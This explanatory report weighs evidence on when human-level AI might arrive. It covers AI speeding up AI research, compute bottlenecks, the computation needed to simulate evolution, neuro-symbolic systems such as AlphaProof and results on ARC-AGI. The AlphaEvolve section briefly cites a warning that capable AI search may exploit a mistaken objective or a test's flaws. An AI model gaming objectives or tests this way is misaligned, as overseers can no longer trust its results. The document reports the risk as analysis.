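AI laboratories report that they are rapidly automating their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models did the rating. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months.

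The share of code or tasks that AI handles doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI writes 80% of the code, but programming was only a small part of what held research back, the research barely speeds up. Productivity surveys come closer to measuring the speedup. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain. But people judge their own productivity gains badly. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, even though they believed it had sped them up.

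Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole projects by giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often agents would fail, but they suggest that the agents' judgement about research lags behind their coding.

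If AI had doubled the pace of progress, the models themselves should also have improved faster. Growth in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, sped up by about 90% in April 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and rose at a rate of about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These rates rule out a sustained doubling over the period, at least in released models, which reflect research from some months earlier. AI may still have helped keep the pace steady as new ideas became harder to find.

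Cunningham and colleagues used the same index to ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. Three quantities have to multiply to more than one:

(efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from efficiency) > 1

They estimate the first at 1, assuming that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds around 7 points. So each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

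To see how close this is, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI was no help to researchers at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff claimed, productivity rose about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the true gain is probably smaller, because the authors consider the fourfold figure a likely overestimate.

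The threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. With the tenfold rate instead of the threefold one, the threshold drops to about 7%, and Anthropic's figure would exceed it. With Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold rate, it rises to about 23%. The top of METR's survey range, a twofold gain, equals 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every case. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining by mid-2026, unless the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and the highest reported productivity gain are both roughly right. But the productivity figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest gains per point are probably higher.

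Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute still falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect it in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster. They also think the acceleration could remain narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at improving algorithms while its other abilities, which HLMI also requires, advance at the old pace.

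### Is compute or labour the bottleneck?

AI can supply research labour in enormous quantities, but experiments also need computers. How far the labour can speed things up depends on how well it substitutes for experiments. A simple formula shows how much is at stake:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour and compute both start at 1, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Now let labour become infinite while compute stays the same. If ρ is −1, output can never more than double. At −0.15, which METR gives as the AI Futures Model's median estimate, it can grow about 100-fold. At 0, which METR's own model assumes, there is no limit. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

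Nobody has measured ρ well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from how laboratories responded to changes in the price of researchers relative to compute, but their results were inconclusive. Still, OpenAI's heavy use of compute for experiments in 2024 suggests that laboratories consider experiments important.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings are a further reason to expect a compute bottleneck. If the most valuable inventions show their full advantage only in large training runs, a million automated researchers limited to small experiments could miss them. Lifland, however, expects that a project with abundant labour would shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. Researchers with better taste would also waste less compute on ideas that don't work.

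The ideal test would randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could instead ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost as much progress as doubling both, automated labour could speed up research a great deal. The pace will depend mostly on how quickly laboratories can get more chips if extra researchers alone would add very little.

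## Could human-level intelligence be evolved on computers?

Natural selection produced human brains without anyone understanding how intelligence works. A project with enough computing power might produce human-level AI the same way, even if deep learning turned out to lack some essential idea. It would start with a large population of simulated creatures, each with a genome that determines how its nervous system grows. The creatures would live in a simulated world or take tests. The program would copy the genomes of the most successful creatures with small random changes, and repeat the process for as many generations as necessary.

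Evolving intelligence takes far more computation than ordinary deep learning. In deep learning, the training program calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. Simulated evolution scores each creature only as a whole, and most random changes are useless or harmful.

### Where the figure of 10^41 FLOP comes from

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed between the first animals with neurons and modern humans:

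FLOP = animals alive at once × FLOP/s per nervous system × seconds since the first neurons

Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. Around 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she allowed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

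Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mistakenly gives it as 10^45. With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, that total would require each worm to perform 10^8 FLOP/s, 10,000 times her figure.

He also says that Cotra was right to treat the computation done by every animal except nematodes as negligible. Humans are an exception today, since their seven billion brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform almost as much computation as all the nematodes. But before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, whose brains together performed at most a thousandth as much as the nematodes.

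Insects are harder to dismiss because including them could greatly increase the estimate. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made a deliberately high estimate by assuming that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5. They then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Even a very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, which brings the total to 10^28 FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's figure. Most insects probably have much smaller brains than a fruit fly, perhaps with only a few thousand neurons.

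Their published range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s is the speed a computer would need to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, not the total computation. The low end looks like a mistake, because the least demanding models they mention need 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than life would take at least 10^34 FLOP/s. Multiplying the corrected range by the seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is just below the bottom of that range.

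Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and she gave reasons why it might be too low. It leaves out the evolution that took place before true neurons existed. For creatures with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA could also take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra used the anchor as something close to an upper bound. The MTAIR team wanted a best estimate of what it would take to evolve HLMI, so it added three adjustments:

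requirement = (nervous systems + environment) × luck ÷ speed-up

The environment term is the computation needed to simulate each animal's surroundings. Earlier estimates ignored it because a human brain performs far more computation than a detailed video game, and people can function well inside a video game. This argument is weaker for worms. If a nematode's nervous system needs only 10^4 FLOP/s, then simulating the soil, chemicals and other creatures around each worm at 10^6 FLOP/s takes 100 times as much computation as simulating the worm itself, and the total rises to 10^43.

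A coarser world would take much less compute to simulate. Spread over the Earth's surface, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s comes to about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. Using the same amount again to simulate an environment would give every ten-metre square 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is plenty for game-like physics. But each square metre holds about two million worms, so this would be enough only if most worms could share a rough approximation of their surroundings.

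### Was evolution lucky?

MTAIR's luck factor is roughly the number of Earth-like planets that evolve something like an early jellyfish for each one that goes on to evolve a technological species. We can't assume this factor is 1 just because evolution succeeded on the only planet we have been able to examine closely. Our own planet was bound to be one of the successes, which is an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, that planet's inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them.

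Whether our existence is any evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, in this case everyone God created. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world are, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely, and learning your room number makes the odds even.

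The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. If someone initially considered the easy case and the one-in-10^1000 case equally likely, the assumption would make the easy case 10^1000 times as likely, and no biological evidence could realistically outweigh that. Many people would distrust the assumption for this reason. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it.

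Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence leaves the question open, so the evidence has to come from facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. The effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate evolutionary branches. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food.

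This makes it unlikely that getting from the first nervous systems to a crow's abilities took extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the path:

- The common ancestor may itself have been the lucky part. Eyes evolved many times, for instance, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had.
- A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards general intelligence.
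- No other lineage has reached human level. However, the first species to do so may prevent others from following, so this isn't strong evidence that the last stretch is hard.

### What the timing shows

The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our evolution that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence. Intelligence took over 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier. There is no obvious reason for the typical time to match the lifetime of a star, so Carter concluded that it is probably much longer.

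The economist Robin Hanson later argued that there could have been only a limited number of "hard steps", meaning steps that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. He compares evolution to a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the few burglars who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours each. So we can't tell how hard a step was from how long it took on Earth. But the time left over is about as long as a typical hard step took, so many hard steps would leave little time to spare.

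In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, the share of successful planets that would have finished as early as we did is

(4.4 / 5.5)^n

This comes to 21% with seven hard steps and about 1% with 20. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

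A small number of steps can still be a serious obstacle, because the model limits how many there were, not their difficulty. If only one planet in a million got past some step after the first neurons, the luck factor would be a million and the requirement would rise from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Steps before the first neurons, such as the origin of life, matter much less to engineers, who can start with artificial neurons that already work. Those early steps would still be an obstacle, though, if real neurons have some rare and important property that the artificial ones lack.

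### Finding the right environment

Evolving human-level intelligence on computers would require both enough computation and an environment that rewards intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis holds that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence, so it matters here as much as in deep learning. The hypothesis would be more plausible if our evolutionary past included a hard step.

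The kind of luck also matters. If Earth was unusual only in its environment, for example because its climate stayed stable for hundreds of millions of years, the MTAIR team leaves the luck factor at 1, since programmers can make the simulated climate stable. But if intelligence depended on an unusual sequence of predators, foods and rivals, programmers would first have to work out that sequence.

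Another dispute is about embodiment, the idea that intelligence can develop only in a creature with a body that acts on a physical world. Its supporters argue that this is how a creature learns what its concepts refer to and acquires an intuitive grasp of physics. Opponents expect that a mixture of text, images and other data would be enough. If the supporters are right, fewer environments would work, and those would take more computation to simulate. Using real robots would avoid having to simulate physics, but evolution would then have to run in real time, and repeating its important stages might take millions of years.

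Shulman and Bostrom think that artificial tests of abstract reasoning and problem-solving would probably work better than an environment that closely resembles nature, which would also reward fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. That is plausible, but the tests would have to be ones that creatures couldn't pass with narrow tricks.

### How large a speed-up would it take?

Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule at its peak. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^29 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules of energy a year, so the computation would use about 170 million years' worth. Even chips 100,000 times as efficient would need about 1,700 years' worth.

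The largest training runs use far less computation than evolution did. At Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution, and the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would take as much as about five and a half hours. Simulated evolution would need a speed-up of 5 × 10^11 to fit into that run. This figure doesn't include the computation needed to simulate the environment or any allowance for luck.

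The MTAIR team identified three ways to evolve intelligence with less computation. Engineers could use a much smaller population, since the number of animals on Earth depends on how much life the planet can support, not on how many are needed to evolve intelligence. They could select for intelligence from the start, which would take fewer generations. They could also test each creature briefly instead of simulating its whole life. If these methods reduced computation by factors of a million, a thousand and a thousand, the combined reduction would be a factor of 10^12. But the savings work against one another, because a smaller population produces fewer useful mutations in each generation and so may need more generations.

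Natural selection is very wasteful from an engineer's point of view. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and much of the selection is for winning contests between parasites and immune systems. Selection also often works against larger brains, because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and saw no way to narrow this range.

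But leaving out worms wouldn't reduce the computation enough. Suppose 10 million people with modern brains had been alive throughout the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Their brains would have performed about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, ten million times the 2030 run. Our ancestors were fewer and had smaller brains for most of that time, but even a hundredth of this total is 100,000 times the 2030 run. The largest reductions would have to come in the last stage, where each creature takes a lot of computation to simulate and the abilities under selection are the hardest to test.

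A project with 10^29 FLOP available would therefore have little reason to use it on simulated evolution. Deep learning has already produced systems that can write software, using only as much computation as it would take to simulate 50 seconds of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubted that computers could repeat evolution within a century, but they found more merit in an argument that uses evolution only as evidence that workable designs for intelligence aren't extremely hard to find. If so, engineers could find one by some other method.

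### Evolution guided by language models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to evolve computer programs. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Because the model has learned from a huge amount of human code, its proposals are far more likely to be useful than random mutations.

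AlphaEvolve saves computation by using a model that deep learning has already produced. Its results don't show that blind selection could create such a model with little computation. On the MTAIR map, it fits better under deep learning, as a way for AI to speed up algorithmic progress.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares how quickly different kinds of evolution adapt, from Darwinian selection to a process directed by AI agents. It warns that more capable AI systems may also be quicker to find whatever behaviour a mistaken objective rewards, without correcting the objective. AlphaEvolve is useful for problems such as making a program run faster, where a computer can check the result. Nobody has an equally reliable test for general intelligence, so a more efficient search could simply find the test's flaws sooner.

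## Do hybrid statistical-symbolic systems need less compute, and what software do they lack?

AlphaEvolve combines a language model with an ordinary program that tests the model's suggestions. Some people who doubt that deep learning alone can reach HLMI hope that more tightly integrated combinations, called hybrid or neuro-symbolic systems, can. In these systems, a trained neural network provides perception and good guesses, while explicit symbols, rules, programs or search provide exact reasoning.

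The rules can be simple. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), a robot-learning system learned from demonstrations that a disk can move onto another object if both are clear on top and the other object is larger. This rule doesn't depend on the number of disks, so a planner can apply it to a taller stack than any in the demonstrations.

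### How AlphaProof works

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Suppose it has to prove that for any number n, some prime is larger than n.

1. Lean displays the state of the proof, meaning the facts established so far and the goals that remain.
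2. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes this state as input and proposes several next steps, called tactics. One tactic might introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The network also estimates how many steps the proof still needs.
3. Lean runs each tactic and rejects any that break its rules. Each valid tactic leads to a new state, such as one where the remaining goal is to show that p is larger than n.
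4. A search program chooses which state to extend next. It favours states that the network rates as close to a finished proof, but it also tries some that it has hardly explored.
5. When no goals remain, Lean checks the whole proof. The network then trains on the steps of the successful proof, which improves both its proposals and its estimates.

The network started from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. To give it more practice, a version of Google's Gemini translated about a million ordinary maths problems into 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

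At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another DeepMind hybrid, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants get nine hours for all six problems, but AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its three, training on hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem in that time.

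Training AlphaProof took a lot of computation. Translating the problems used about 100,000 chip-days, and the main stage of reinforcement learning used another 80,000. The chips have about the same peak speed as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the total is:

180,000 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. It excludes the compute used to train Gemini, and the system can only prove theorems.

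### The bitter lesson

The MTAIR team calculated the hardware requirement for hybrids by multiplying the requirement for deep learning by a factor that could be above or below 1. They had no measurements on which to base this factor. For the software, they used their stopgap about how easily intelligence improves and added that success is less likely if the "bitter lesson" is right.

The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods overtake these systems as computers get faster. Chess and Go were two of his examples.

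Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected that symbolic systems don't have to be built by hand. He imagined an algorithm that explains a huge amount of raw data by building a large graph of variables and their probable relationships. The graph would be symbolic, but the algorithm would also be statistical and would improve with more compute, so the bitter lesson wouldn't count against it.

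The MTAIR team agreed and went a little further, taking the lesson to be only that, among methods good enough to compete, the one that uses compute better tends to win as compute grows. A system with many hand-built parts could be that method. They also wondered whether hand-built knowledge would become more worthwhile if compute stopped growing.

AlphaProof fits Byrnes's description fairly well. People designed Lean by hand, but the network learned its strategies from millions of attempts, and extra compute kept helping. It solved 33% of a set of past IMO problems with two minutes of one chip's time per problem, and 58% with 500 chip-days per problem, 360,000 times as much. Sutton named search, along with learning, as a method that scales well, so his argument counts mainly against hybrids that need people to write new symbols for every subject.

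### Are both halves necessary?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, because they learn approximate patterns. A rule with variables, like the one for moving disks, applies equally to every case. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, thinks deep learning is good at quick, approximate judgements, but that solving an unfamiliar problem exactly means finding a program that fits a few examples. There are too many possible programs to try them all, so he wants neural networks to guide the search.

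Olympiad mathematics stopped looking like strong evidence for this view in 2025, when an OpenAI language model reached a gold-medal score at the IMO with proofs in ordinary language. Its developers told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning and given the model more time to reason before answering. Hubert and colleagues' paper, published that November, still described the IMO as out of reach for language models. The OpenAI result shows that a system can reach this level without a formal checker, but we can't use it to compare how much compute the two approaches need, because OpenAI hasn't published how much its model used.

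Results in geometry raise the opposite doubt, whether the neural half is necessary. In the original AlphaGeometry, a symbolic engine deduces everything it can from a diagram. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests a new point to add, and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems this way. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the 30 without any neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and that simple rules for choosing the points raised this to 28.

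The language model therefore contributed little more than chance could on these problems. Learning may matter more for the hardest ones. TongGeometry, the hybrid in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30, but it needed a network that estimated how promising each position was to solve the two most difficult.

### What have researchers measured?

The most direct comparison of energy use is *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), from Tufts University. Two systems played the Towers of Hanoi with a simulated robot arm, using blocks instead of disks. The neural system, π0, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The team fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete games. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks. It locates the blocks with a detector,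 plans the moves with a symbolic planner, and carries out each move with small neural networks.

| | Neural system | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks (absent from training) | 0% | 78% |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 8.0 | 0.83 |

Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* claims that hybrid systems could use 100 times less energy than current ones. In the measurements, the hybrid used about 80 times less energy for training and 10 times less in use. The training figure leaves out the energy used to train π0 on many other tasks before the team fine-tuned it. Including that energy would widen the gap, but much of it went into abilities the hybrid doesn't have.

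The three-block result is weaker evidence for symbolic planning than it looks. The game takes seven moves with three blocks. If each move succeeded independently, with probability 0.87 for the neural system and 0.99 for the hybrid, they would finish 38% (0.87^7) and 93% (0.99^7) of their games. These figures are close to the actual results, so the gap may mostly reflect how reliably each system picked up and placed a block. Independence is only a rough assumption, though, because the neural system's failures clustered early in the game. Duggan and colleagues also gave a version of π0 perfect plans to follow, and it didn't finish a single game.

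The four-block game is a better test of planning. The neural system tended to repeat the movements it had learned for three blocks, whereas the hybrid planned a new sequence.

Savings on real robots have been smaller. *SkipVLA* (2026) added classical planning to two neural systems for pick-and-place tasks, which cut energy use by 52% in one and 29% in the other.

Two other experiments show that a hybrid's advantage depends heavily on the neural system it is compared with. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a small version of Gemini did far better on block and Hanoi puzzles when it translated the scene into symbols for a search program than when it planned by itself. But when planning by itself, it had to produce the plan in one pass, without the long reasoning that newer models use. Duggan and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave an optimal plan for 84% of Hanoi puzzles, while two much smaller models never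 gave a valid one. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a neural robot controller's success on a set of multi-step tasks from 17% to 98%.

None of these experiments measures MTAIR's factor, which applies to the compute needed to train HLMI. HLMI has to understand language, images and people, and a hybrid may still need a large neural network for that. If symbolic methods eliminated 90% of the training compute, the requirement would fall tenfold, but eliminating 10% would hardly change it.

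Even a large compute saving would have a modest effect on when the hardware is ready. Suppose the 80-fold saving from the Hanoi puzzle somehow carried over to HLMI. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the hybrid's hardware would be ready less than two years before deep learning's. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap would be about three and a half years.

### Symbolic steps on AI chips

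A FLOP count can understate the hardware a hybrid needs, because AI chips run many symbolic steps inefficiently. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI*, profiled seven hybrids. The neural parts mostly did matrix multiplication, which suits these chips. The symbolic parts did little arithmetic on each piece of data they fetched from memory, so they used less than 10% of the chip's arithmetic units.

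*NSFlow* (2025) gives figures for one of these systems, which solves visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. Its symbolic steps account for 19% of the operations but 87% of the running time. Each symbolic operation therefore takes about 29 times as long as a neural one:

(87 / 19) / (13 / 81) ≈ 29

If the symbolic operations ran as fast as the neural ones, the whole program would take about a sixth of the time. To match the speed of a purely neural system on the same chip, a hybrid like this would need to use less than a sixth as many operations. Special hardware could recover some of the lost speed, and both *NSFlow* and *CogSys* (2025) propose designs.

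But this penalty doesn't apply to every hybrid. The Tufts system ran without a graphics chip because its planner and small networks needed little computation. However, such planning can require much more computation in larger problems, because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of objects and actions.

### ARC-AGI-2 as a test over time

Chollet's ARC-AGI-2 should suit hybrids well. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. A candidate rule written as a program is easy to check against the examples.

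*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest, gives a top score of 24%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. It identifies the "refinement loop" as the main theme of the year's progress. In this loop, a system produces a program or model, gets feedback on it, and uses the feedback to make a slightly better version. Some entries refined explicit programs, but others adjusted the weights of a neural network, so the contest did not test symbolic methods alone.

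Systems that coordinated several commercial models then scored much higher but cost much more. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, lists one that scored 72.9% at $38.90 per puzzle. The advantage of coordinating several models lasted a few months at most, because by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90% by itself, at a cost per task that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

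This looks like the bitter lesson on a very short timescale, though the coordinated system was also made of general models. It's also hard to know how much GPT-5.6's training drew on earlier hybrids, since a developer can train a model to propose, check and revise answers without any outside program.

The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, shows more clearly which kinds of added software carry over to new problems. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness (software around the model), but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

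General-purpose harnesses have done better. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of that model, scored 7.8% in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from it by keeping its reasoning between moves and summarising old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes for later use. These additions work like a better memory and contain no rules about the games. The results are evidence that the software around a network matters a great deal, but not that this software has to reason symbolically.

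### Who writes the symbols?

A symbolic program can reason only about what its language can express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that expanding AlphaGeometry's language raised its coverage of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 from 66% to 88%. The new system, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84% of all the problems, or about 95% of those it could express.

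AlphaProof had similar trouble with translation. Its translator gave a correct Lean version of 60% of a sample of IMO problems on the first try, but only 33% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. For the 2024 contest, experts translated the problems by hand. Even with its most compute-intensive method, AlphaProof solved only 20% of past combinatorics problems, compared with 76% in number theory. Lean's library also lacked much of the geometry that olympiad problems use, so DeepMind needed AlphaGeometry 2.

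These problems come from a subject that people have spent centuries making precise. HLMI would also have to do jobs like hiring staff and negotiating contracts, where nobody has written down a complete set of objects and rules. Hybrids mainly lack software that can choose useful symbols for an unfamiliar situation and revise them when they prove incomplete. Hubert and colleagues raise a version of this problem within mathematics, where research often requires new concepts but AlphaProof works with a fixed library.

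The Tufts hybrid learned its rules from demonstrations, so people didn't have to write every rule. But people still labelled the actions in those demonstrations, and the system had to recognise only a few coloured blocks. Language models are the most promising translators for broader use, and AlphaProof has already used Gemini as one. If hybrids rely on language models, much of the missing software will have to come from progress in deep learning.

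### Does a language model with tools count?

By 2026 leading language models could write and run programs, search databases and check proofs in Lean. Marcus counts such tool use as a success for hybrid systems. An advocate of scaling could reply that these systems are still deep learning, with symbolic software only as a tool, because the network learned when to use the tools and how to interpret the results.

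The research literature doesn't settle which systems count as hybrids. Wan and colleagues adapt a broad classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which covers both neural systems that call symbolic programs and symbolic programs that call neural networks. They put the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero in the second group, because a search program calls a network for each position. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes ProofNet++, which uses Lean or a similar program to check a language model's proofs, as neuro-symbolic, but introduces Kimina-Prover, which mixes ordinary language with Lean code, without that label.

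The choice of definition changes the forecast:

| What counts as a hybrid | Example | Compute compared with deep learning | Missing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network that uses symbolic tools | A language model that runs code | About the same | Whatever deep learning lacks |
| A network that learns from a symbolic checker | AlphaProof | Unknown | Checkers for work other than mathematics and programming |
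| A symbolic program that directs neural parts | The Tufts robot | Far less in one puzzle, unknown for HLMI | Symbols for open-ended work |

Under the broadest definition, hybrids are already among the most capable AI systems, and they will probably reach HLMI whenever deep learning does. Treating them as a separate route then adds almost nothing to a forecast, because the same system would count for both routes. Under the narrowest definition, a hybrid might need much less compute, but no such system is close to general ability, and nobody can say when the necessary software will exist.

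The narrower reading fits the MTAIR model better, because the team kept hybrids separate from deep learning with ordinary advances, and running code has become an ordinary advance. Checkers are becoming one too, since developers now routinely train language models on programming tasks with automatic tests. That leaves systems whose central reasoning is symbolic. For those, the date depends much more on who or what will write the symbols than on the compute factor.

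## Could algorithms copied from the brain run on existing hardware?

Two routes on the MTAIR map borrow from the brain without rebuilding a particular brain. In the cognitive-science approach, researchers copy how the mind learns and reasons, for example by building in a young child's sense that objects still exist when out of sight. In neuromorphic AI, engineers copy only low-level features, such as neurons that communicate in spikes.

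In his comments on the MTAIR model, Byrnes objected to the term "cognitive science" and said he preferred "brain algorithms". The code that trains a neural network is much simpler than the network it produces, and most cognitive scientists study adults, whose brains have already done most of their learning. If human intelligence is mostly a product of learning, engineers need to know how the brain learns and can ignore most of what psychologists know about the result.

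### Why software is the main barrier

The MTAIR team used the human lifetime anchor as the hardware requirement for both routes. A machine that learns the way people do should need about as much computation to train as a person's brain performs while growing up. Even with Cotra's multiplier of about 1,000, which partly allows for what evolution built into newborns, the requirement is around 10^27 FLOP. A site as large as Colossus 2 could perform that much computation in less than a month.

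So unless the multiplier is far larger than Cotra's, both routes now lack only the software. Cheaper chips would still help, because the same budget would cover more failed experiments. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, estimates that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP and that this much computation costs roughly $200,000. At that price, $200 million would pay for 1,000 attempts.

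The MTAIR team's stopgap for the cognitive-science software was to assume that a simpler brain would be easier to copy.

### Is the cortex simple?

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks the cortex starts out nearly random and runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere, whether a unit ends up handling vision or language. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. A complete theory would let someone write a program that could do whatever the cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

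His evidence for simplicity is that the design has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the savannah.

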